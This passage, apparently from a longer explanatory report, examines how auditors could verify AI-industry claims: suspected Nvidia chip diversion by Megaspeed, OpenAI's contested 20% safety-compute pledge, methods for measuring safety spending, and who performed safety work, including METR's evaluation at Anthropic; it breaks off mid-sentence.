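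In this kind of inspection, called an end-use check, officials visit the place named in the export papers and compare the equipment with the sales records. As with segments of a training run, they can check a random sample instead of every chip. They should choose the serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records, because an operator's own list could leave out chips that it had already moved. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centres, so inspectors may also have to visit several sites on the same day so that it can't show them the same chips twice.

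Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, including the signal's trip there and back, it must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it arrive sooner. The operator could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and answering from another machine near the server.

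Customs records are another source. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with the customs authority whether any of Speedmatrix's AI chips left the country. The ministry says Speedmatrix could import the chips without a permit. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance US chips, and the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one. Exporting such chips after that date would therefore be unlawful, but the missing permit does not show that Speedmatrix did so.

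### Who worked there and who used the chips

Reporters from two newspapers visited Megaspeed's Singapore headquarters in late 2025. One found the door locked, and the other found two people at work. The company claimed on LinkedIn to have between 201 and 500 employees. Its Australian subsidiary listed a newspaper vendor as its director, and the man's father said he had never heard of Megaspeed.

The empty offices are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a provider that rents space in other companies' data centres can leave much of the physical work to them, and its own engineers may work remotely. Payroll records would show whether Megaspeed had hundreds of staff. An auditor should also ask who installed the servers and who held the administrator accounts, because those people could say which customers used the chips.

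The investigators have to distinguish the suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China from the suspicion that it kept them in Southeast Asia and let Chinese companies use them over the internet. In the second case, every chip would pass a location check.

Remote use was widely thought to be legal. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already prohibited it when a restricted company was a data centre's main user, which BIS determines with a 50% test. The National Law Review's article on the new rule calls this interpretation retroactive and predicts that it will surprise many companies. If Megaspeed rented most of a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese company in 2024, both sides could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the rental was legal. Data centres that already provide such access above the new limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November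 2026, to obtain a licence.

### Denials and investigations

Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. It has since hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. In October 2025 Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In November 2026 Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets or national security. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

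The US government has not confirmed Megaspeed's account of the inspections. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, and Justice then took over a criminal investigation. The statement does not include the inspectors' findings.

Nvidia's own inspection carries less weight than a government's because Nvidia was selling Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also reportedly had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November, and the company has begun an independent investigation. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also set up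 an export control committee.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed continued to buy chips afterwards. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState, reports that he asks whether the list included Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it covered only the parent's name, the subsidiary Speedmatrix could have kept ordering without anyone at Nvidia breaking the company's ban.

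On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that the listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. McGuire argues that it will have little effect on chips made in Taiwan because the department left out a designation that would have extended it to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced Nvidia chips wherever they are made.

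No court has ruled on the suspected diversion. US officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the authorities had released Huang because they had no basis for further prosecution, but that they were still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws.

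### A case that ended in a conviction

Prosecutors had more direct evidence against Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's announcement that December, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million in bank transfers from China that helped pay for the scheme.

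The false papers were central to the case because they connected particular chips to a lie about their destination. The payments helped to show who wanted the chips, but receiving money from China is not a crime. Prosecutors did not have to show which company ended up using the chips or what it trained on them, since the offence was complete once the goods left under false papers. Hsu pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence.

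Nobody has published a comparable document in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia could legally sell to a Singapore company with a Malaysian subsidiary, and Speedmatrix could legally import the chips. To prove diversion, investigators would need to show that particular chips later went to China. To prove unlawful remote use, they would need customer records and a court that accepted BIS's reading of the 2023 rule.

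### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it could show about Megaspeed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Swiftdata holds all the shares; when directors joined and left | Who ran the company without being a director; who lent it money |
| Site visits | Which chips were present and installed that day | Where missing chips went; who used the others remotely |
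| Payment tracing | Who financed the chips and who paid to use them | Whether a lender gave orders; where the chips are |

Tracing payments would probably add the most to what is publicly known about Megaspeed, because investigators could follow rent payments to its customers and loans to its backers. But if a Singapore reseller paid the rent for a Chinese developer, investigators could trace the money only as far as the reseller unless they also obtained its bank records. Login records could help identify the people who ran the jobs, and workload records could show whether they were training a model. The provider usually holds both kinds of records, and in this case the provider is Megaspeed, the company under investigation.

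## Checking how much goes to safety work

Login and workload records don't show why a developer ran a job, so an auditor needs other evidence to check a developer's claim that it uses a fifth of its compute for safety work. The best-documented case is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge.

### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made the pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the pledge. OpenAI first dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years" to solving the problem, and adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

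The longer version specifies a time period and assigns the compute to a problem instead of a team. OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. Readers could reasonably assume that the existing efforts would not count toward the 20%.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) reported, citing six sources who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The sources said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. One source said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant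 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

Five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to OpenAI on 22 July to ask whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI was upholding a commitment of at least 20% of the compute it had secured, over several years. He said the company had always meant this to cover safety efforts in all its teams. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

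Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, without limiting it to compute the company already had. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also left out this limit in a post on 1 August, which NDTV reproduces, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

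*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage on the pledge from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

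Two investigations almost two years apart both reported that the team received little compute, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because under the longer version the company has until July 2027 and can count work by other teams. Kwon's reply also widened the purpose of the compute from controlling superintelligent AI, as stated in 2023, to AI safety in general by 2024. That could include the work on current products that OpenAI had originally described as additional.

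### The denominator

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by mid-2023. The fifth it pledged would be 20 units, or 5 units a year over four years. If the company used 1,000 units in a later year, it could keep its pledge with only 0.5% of that year's compute.

"Compute secured" might instead mean capacity, such as a set of chips that can do 100 units of work every year. A fifth of that would be 20 units a year. Altman's wording has no cut-off date, so under it the company would have to give safety work a fifth of all the compute it used.

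| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute in a year when the company uses 1,000 units | Share of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of a fixed stock of 100 units, spread over four years | 5 units | 0.5% |
| 20% of a capacity of 100 units a year | 20 units | 2% |
| 20% of all compute the company uses | 200 units | 20% |

The largest amount is 40 times the smallest. Press reports added other interpretations. The South China Morning Post, for example, wrote in 2023 that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". If the company secured 2,000 units in that period, this interpretation would require 400 units in total instead of 20.

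The New Yorker's 1–2% is a share of the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI used 200 units during the team's first year, the team received 2–4 units, less than the 5 it would have received on an even schedule. If OpenAI used 500 units, even 1% would have provided those 5 units. Comparing 1–2% directly with 20% therefore probably exaggerates the shortfall, at least under the least demanding reading of the pledge.

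The age of the chips affects the share too. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, less than a third of an H100's. A developer with 10,000 H100s and 2,500 A100s could give safety researchers all its A100s and say that they had 20% of its chips, but they would have only about 7% of its peak computing power. Measuring the pledge in FLOP instead of chip-hours would avoid this problem.

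The New Yorker reported that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for about 14,000 chips running continuously for four years. The Superalignment team had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it, so this would be more than 500 chips per person. That makes it more plausible that OpenAI expected other teams to use some of the compute, and it is consistent with Murati's reported remark that the promise was unrealistic.

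### Narrow and broad definitions

An auditor also has to decide which jobs count as safety work. Many projects make a model both safer and more profitable. For example, in training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This can make a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, but it also makes the chatbot better at following ordinary instructions, which is what customers pay for. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), such training was one of three pillars of OpenAI's approach to alignment research.

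Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal that a model is deceiving its users or help engineers correct mistakes in a product. Security staff protect a model's weights from theft by criminals and also by competitors. Even the Superalignment team's main goal had an obvious commercial use. OpenAI wanted the team to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person, and such a system could probably do other AI research too.

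OpenAI seems to use a broad definition when it counts safety staff. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, said during the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of live news coverage. His count included the teams that build guardrails, write the rules for model behaviour and carry out investigations.

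The comparison below applies two definitions, both based on OpenAI's own wording, to a hypothetical developer that uses 1,000 units of compute in a year. The narrow definition follows the 2023 announcement and covers only research on controlling future, much more capable systems. The broad definition follows Altman's 2024 post and covers all safety efforts in the company.

| Project | Units | Narrow | Broad |
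|---|---|---|---|
| Research on supervising models smarter than people | 6 | Included | Included |
| Interpretability | 4 | Included | Included |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | 10 | Excluded | Included |
| Security monitoring | 10 | Excluded | Included |
| Filters that block harmful requests | 30 | Excluded | Included |
| Training the chatbot on human feedback | 140 | Excluded | Included |
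| All other training and services | 800 | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Safety share** | | **1%** | **20%** |

The developer could report a safety share of 1% or 20% and still describe every job accurately. Feedback training makes up 140 of the 190 units in dispute, so an auditor should decide how to treat it before turning to the smaller items.

An auditor could count only the compute that the project would not have used without its safety part. Suppose a tenth of the feedback examples concern harmful requests, and training without them would use a tenth less compute. The auditor would then count 14 of the 140 units, and the broad total would fall to 74 units, or 7.4%. This is harder with interpretability, because a single experiment can serve both safety and other purposes. The developer could list such projects separately as mixed work, so that readers can include or exclude them.

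Classifying work by the team's name is simpler but unreliable, because a product team may test a model for dangerous abilities and a safety team may spend months improving a product. Tracing who received the results helps only somewhat. If a safety team's work went straight into a product, it may have been ordinary product development, but methods for making models safer also have to go into products eventually to protect anyone.

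### What outsiders have measured

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect. In one informal analysis, a researcher gathered the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. A language model then estimated from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of publications about safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The researcher admitted that the link between publications and the resources a company devotes to safety was dubious.

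The count also missed many posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate website for alignment research, which could explain some of the apparent decline. Google DeepMind's list includes scientific work that has little to do with language models, so its safety share looks smaller. All three companies withhold most of their research on making leading models more capable, so their safety shares look larger. The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

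Even a complete list of a company's publications would count each one equally, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. Publications can show which safety topics a company works on and is willing to discuss, but they are very weak evidence of how much compute it used.

Financial data are closer to what an auditor needs. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three developers for all or part of 2025. Computing for research and development accounted for 42% of expenses at Anthropic, 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they had to publish before going public. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it comes from press reports, based partly on the company's own projections.

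Epoch's breakdown has no category for safety. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development. Safety's share could have been 1% ($41 million) or 20% ($820 million), and Epoch's figures would be the same. They can at most set an upper limit on how much a company spent on this kind of computing for safety.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine developers' safety practices on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. None of the indicators measures compute or money spent on safety. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

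The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the other four were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These four received the lowest scores in the index. That may be because they do less about safety, but the experts also had less information about them, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

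### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

No major developer appears to have published its total safety compute or spending in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI did disclose one contribution, a £5.6 million pledge in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund had more than £27 million in total for about 60 projects.

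A grant like this is fairly easy to verify because the fund has its own record of the payment, but no second party can confirm how much goes to internal safety work. The grant is also worth about $7.5 million (at $1.35 to the pound), less than 1% of the $1 billion at which The New Yorker valued the compute pledged in 2023.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four commitments: internal controls on AI models, a team to oversee them, independent assessments by an outside party, and a board committee to receive the findings. None of them specifies a share of compute or money for safety work. The outside assessors might be well placed to check such a share, but a company would first have to declare one.

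### An audit that could check the share

Before the work begins, the developer and the auditor should agree in writing on what counts as safety work, with examples for difficult cases, and on the total against which they will measure its share. They should also choose a unit and a minimum share for each year. For example, a developer might promise that safety work will account for at least 5% of all the FLOP its chips perform each calendar year, not counting training on human feedback. Publishing these rules with the pledge would make clear what the developer had promised.

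The developer would then label every job with a purpose code when it starts, before staff know how the experiment will turn out. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, and the developer could set it to reject any job without a code. Staff could correct mistakes later, but the system would record who made each change and why. Otherwise, a company short of its target in December could quietly relabel old jobs.

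At the end of the year, the auditor would add up the labelled jobs and compare the total with the financial ledger and the cluster's own records. Suppose the cluster performed 1,000 units of work but the labelled jobs add up to 940. If the developer labelled 200 units as safety work and divided by 940, it would report a safety share of 21.3%. The auditor would divide by 1,000 and get 20%.

Quarterly budgets and refused requests, like those Kahn describes, would provide a further check. If a company budgeted 10 units for its safety teams but labelled 200 units as safety work, the auditor would ask which other teams had used the remaining 190. A long list of refused requests would be a reason to look more closely at a company's claim that it had met its target, though it would not prove the claim false.

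The labels could still be wrong, so the auditor would have independent reviewers reclassify a random sample of jobs. The reviewers would see the code, data and purpose of each job, but not the developer's label or the name of the team. Because jobs differ greatly in size, each job's chance of being selected should be proportional to the compute it used.

Suppose the auditor samples 200 jobs labelled as safety work and 200 others. The reviewers agree that 150 of the first 200 are safety work, or 75%, and find that 4 of the other 200 are too, or 2%. The corrected amount is:

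200 × 0.75 + 800 × 0.02 = 166 units

The safety share is therefore about 16.6%. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is roughly two percentage points, so the auditor could report a range of 14.6% to 18.6%. The developer's claim of 20% would be too high even after allowing for chance.

This range does not account for disagreement about what counts as safety work. If a more lenient reviewer accepted 170 of the 200 safety jobs, the estimate would rise to 18.6%. The auditor should therefore have two people review each job separately, then publish both results. At half an hour per job, each reviewer would need 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Their wages would be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

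Reviewers would have to read confidential research, so most developers would probably require them to work on company premises. The audit could fail if staff wrote misleading descriptions of the jobs they ran. To detect this, the auditor could interview the people who ran some of the sampled jobs and check where the results went. Legal penalties for deception might also discourage a company from having staff mislabel jobs on a large scale.

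### Spending and results

A developer can use a lot of compute for safety work without making its models safer. It could repeat old experiments or run small ones on far more chips than they need, and an auditor who looked only at compute would count all of it. A target for safety's share of compute can also penalise efficiency. If a developer halves the compute its safety tests need, their share falls from 4% to 2% even though it has done the same amount of testing.

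The Superalignment team's record gives some support to both sides of this argument, since compute limited what the team could do but was apparently not the only thing it needed. In December 2023, with far less compute than it had expected, the team published research in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

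The objection is a good reason not to treat a spending figure as a safety rating, but the figure may still be worth auditing. OpenAI promised compute, and people may have relied on that promise when making decisions. Leike told The New Yorker that the initiative was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of it had an interest in knowing whether the compute arrived, even if nobody could predict what they would discover with it.

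Measuring results directly is difficult too. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and the grades in the AI Safety Index depend on the judgement of seven people. Outsiders currently can't tell whether companies with better grades also spend more on safety. To find out, researchers would need audited spending figures from several developers over several years and a separate measure of results, such as how often outside testers find dangerous behaviour in each developer's models.

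## Checking who did the work

A developer can report its safety compute correctly and still misstate who did the work. It might declare that 200 people work on safety, that an outside organisation tested its model, or that its own AI system led a quarter of its research. An auditor checking any of these statements has to find out who did the work, who gave the instructions and who paid, since these may be different parties.

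### Job titles and contracts

| Performer | Records of who worked | Records of who directed | Records of who paid | How the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Time records, logins, code history | Task assignments, managers' reviews | Payroll | A "safety researcher" may spend most of the year on products |
| Seconded employee | Logins at the host company | Messages that approve, change or stop jobs | The home company's payroll, repayments by the host | The contract may name a host manager who gives no instructions |
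| Contractor | Timesheets, drafts, account logs | Work orders, comments on drafts | Invoices, bank records | The person who signed may have passed the work on |
| Subcontracted data worker | Logs of the labelling software, identity checks | Task instructions, quality reviews | Every invoice down the chain, then the worker's payslip | The developer's contract names only the first supplier |
| Outside evaluator | Test logs, interview notes | The test plan and later changes to it | Fees, grants, free access to models | The developer may have run the tests itself |
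| AI system | Prompts, transcripts, code history | Names of those who wrote the prompts and approved the results | Compute bills | "Written by AI" may leave out the person who set the task and corrected the output |

A headcount overstates safety work when staff divide their time. Suppose a developer lists 200 safety staff, of whom 80 work only on safety and 120 spend a quarter of their time on it. The list is accurate, but the work amounts to 110 full-time jobs.

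Affiliations can be just as unclear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI systems that do safety research. Chen lists both Anthropic and its fellows programme, and gives a New York University email address. Wen is at UC Berkeley, and Kirchner lists only Anthropic. A count of Anthropic's safety staff might include one or two of them, and would probably omit Wen's hours.

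In the earlier example of seconded staff, logins and payroll would show where the laboratory's engineers worked and who employed them, but an auditor would have to read the engineers' messages to learn who directed them. An auditor also can't tell who performed the work from who paid for it, since a contractor's staff can carry out research that the client owns for tax purposes.

### Time records and floor checks

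The US government buys a lot of work by the hour, so it has long had to check whether contractors' employees exist and did the work billed. PBMares, an accounting firm, points out that labour costs, unlike other costs, aren't backed by third-party invoices or receipts. A contractor can show a supplier's invoice for the steel it buys, but it has only its own timesheets to show for an engineer's hours. Timesheets are therefore more convincing if employees fill them in as they work than if a manager reconstructs them at the end of the quarter.

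The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits the Pentagon's contractors, tests these records through floor checks and labour interviews. According to Cherry Bekaert's *Guidance on DCAA Labor Interviews and Floor Checks*, a floor check verifies that employees exist and that the company's timekeeping controls work. A labour interview tests whether employees charged their hours to the right contract or account. Under the agency's manual, auditors should hold interviews as close as possible to the date of the work, before people forget or agree on a story.

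According to a copy of the agency's audit programme on GovCWiki, auditors warn the contractor that they will make unannounced visits, and the contractor names a representative at each site to accompany them. During the visit, the auditors ask employees for documents that support the work they are charging to the government. For example, an engineer who claims to be designing a radar should be able to show a drawing or test result.

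These audits are no longer guaranteed to be a surprise. Redstone GCI's *What government contractors can expect in a real time labor audit* reports that since August 2023 auditors have been able to schedule them with the contractor to reduce disruption. A dishonest employer with a week's notice could move people to the projects on their timesheets. The representative's presence may also discourage employees from speaking freely.

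It is hard to measure how often floor checks catch false records, because nobody can count the ones auditors miss. A clean result can also make a company careless. In a training scenario from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Direct and Indirect Labor*, a contractor says it does no timekeeping checks of its own because earlier DCAA floor checks found no real problems. Meanwhile, its government business and workforce have been growing.

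An auditor could use the same methods at an AI developer. Suppose 300 employees declare that they work on safety, and the auditor interviews 30 of them at random. If one in ten of the 300 works on something else, the auditor has about a 96% chance of interviewing at least one of them. The auditor would ask each employee to open their current project, then compare it with their time record, recent code changes and cluster jobs. For staff who work from home, a video call at short notice could replace the visit.

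Developers do not usually bill for their researchers' hours, so they may have no time records to check. A developer that intends to declare safety staff would have to start keeping these records beforehand. Weekly records by project would probably be enough. Researchers asked to account for every quarter of an hour would resent it and might invent the details.

### Work that suppliers pass on

Floor checks work only if the auditor visits the place where the work is done. Clothing companies have struggled with this for years. In a supplier labour audit, inspectors visit a factory to check wages, hours and safety, but the factory may have sent part of the order elsewhere.

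*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, covers more than 30,000 orders placed through a global supply chain manager. Suppliers had subcontracted 36% of them without authorisation. That figure is a share of orders, not an audit failure rate, and other buyers' suppliers may be more or less honest. Still, even a perfect inspection of every named factory would have missed at least part of the work on more than a third of these orders. Unauthorised subcontracting often occurs alongside poor working conditions, so inspectors would miss the workplaces they would most want to see.

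Buyers can sometimes predict from their own records which orders a supplier will subcontract without permission. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Brands Can Anticipate Unauthorized Subcontracting of Apparel Manufacturing* reports that a model predicted this with 80% accuracy. On the same mix of orders, a buyer who assumed that no order was subcontracted would be right 64% of the time. The model is therefore useful for choosing which orders to investigate, but it would be wrong about one order in five, which is too often to justify an accusation.

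A simple comparison of hours could serve the same purpose for AI data work, in which workers write, rate or label the examples that models learn from. Suppose a developer orders 60,000 labels that take about 12 minutes each, or about 12,000 hours in total, and the vendor delivers them within a month. If the vendor has 50 workers who each work 160 hours a month, they can supply only 8,000 hours. The other 4,000 may have come from subcontractors, unpaid overtime or software, or the workers may have rushed. The developer already has every figure in this calculation except the vendor's headcount.

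The auditor would then draw a random sample from the labels the developer received and ask the vendor which account and person produced each one. As with chips, the sample should not come from the supplier's own list. The auditor should contact the sampled workers directly and ask to see a payslip. If a payslip names a company the developer has never heard of, the subcontracting chain is longer than the contract suggests.

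### From Anthropic to 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues describe one such chain. To compare AI systems' ideas for making models safer with ideas from people, they bought the human ideas through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert data work. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had on average 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea at $150 an hour, so the accepted ideas would have cost at most $36,000 in researchers' time.

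Surge recruited from a pool of experts whose identity and background it had already checked. Participants wrote their proposals in a web form, and the system tracked their time and checked the text for originality. A second expert then reviewed each proposal and could ask for changes or reject it.

The figure of 28 may understate how many people worked on the proposals. It covers the researchers whose ideas passed, but may leave out those who were replaced after their ideas were rejected and the people who wrote the reviews. For a complete headcount, an auditor would need Surge's list of everyone it paid. The auditor would also compare Anthropic's payments to Surge with the researchers' payslips, because a vendor's fee can make the invoiced rate very different from the rate the worker receives.

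The checks are weaker at establishing whether the ideas came from the researchers. The rules allowed them to use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the concept had to be their own. Time tracking would expose a participant who finished in ten minutes, and an originality check might expose copied text. Neither would reliably catch someone who asked a chatbot for the concept and then spent six hours improving it. A better test would be a short interview in which the reviewer asks the researcher to explain why the method should work and how they would change it if it failed.

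What Anthropic says these people did also matters. It could accurately say "28 outside researchers contributed ideas", but not "28 outside researchers tested our safety methods", because Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals and ran the experiments, and the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results.

This was specialised work at a high hourly rate, so it is poor evidence about wages or conditions in ordinary labelling. The auditor could use the same method there, but would probably find it harder to check identities and obtain payslips with thousands of workers and several layers of subcontractors.

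### Telling outside evaluation from in-house testing

California requires a summary of outside involvement, and an evaluator's name on a report is weak evidence that the summary is accurate. The auditor should find out who chose the tests, who ran them, who held the data and who approved publication.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

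Anthropic's own index of how much of its research Claude performs, published in September, makes a useful comparison.

| | METR's assessment | Anthropic's automation index |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure? | METR chose how to interpret the data, but one main measure was Anthropic's own benchmark index | Anthropic, using a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI |
| Who did the analysis? | METR's staff | Claude, Anthropic's AI model |
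| Who held the data? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who approved publication? | METR approved the conclusions; Anthropic could remove non-public evidence | Anthropic |

METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all its evidence. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If Anthropic miscalculated those scores, the error could have affected METR's estimate. METR also interviewed staff and saw data on training and compute, so it had some way to notice inconsistencies.

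*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

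McCandlish also said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. The published findings support this to some extent. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company that could veto the conclusions would probably have removed that sentence. METR takes no fee for its evaluations, although developers give it access and computing credit.

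It is fair to call this an outside analysis of internal data, but not an independent verification of Anthropic's research speed. METR could examine only what it received, and readers cannot inspect much of the evidence.

In an arrangement further from an outside evaluation, a developer's employees might run a test that an outside group designed, then send the group the scores. The developer could repeat the test until the model passed and report only the last attempt. To detect this, an auditor would need the original dated test plan, a record of which user accounts started each run, and the results of every run. The auditor could use drafts of the report to see whether the developer had asked for changes and whether the evaluator had accepted them.

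Logins may become less useful for distinguishing insiders from outsiders. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. An embedded evaluator may sit in the same office and use the same software as the staff. Marking each account with the person's employer would let the records still distinguish evaluators from staff.

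### Anthropic's automation index

Developers now also declare how much of their work AI does, and the figures depend heavily on what they measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared software. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Both figures could be true. If an engineer spends a day deciding what to build and Claude then writes all of it in ten minutes, Claude gets full credit for the code, but few people would say that it led the project.

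The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without people). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

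IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives the procedure:

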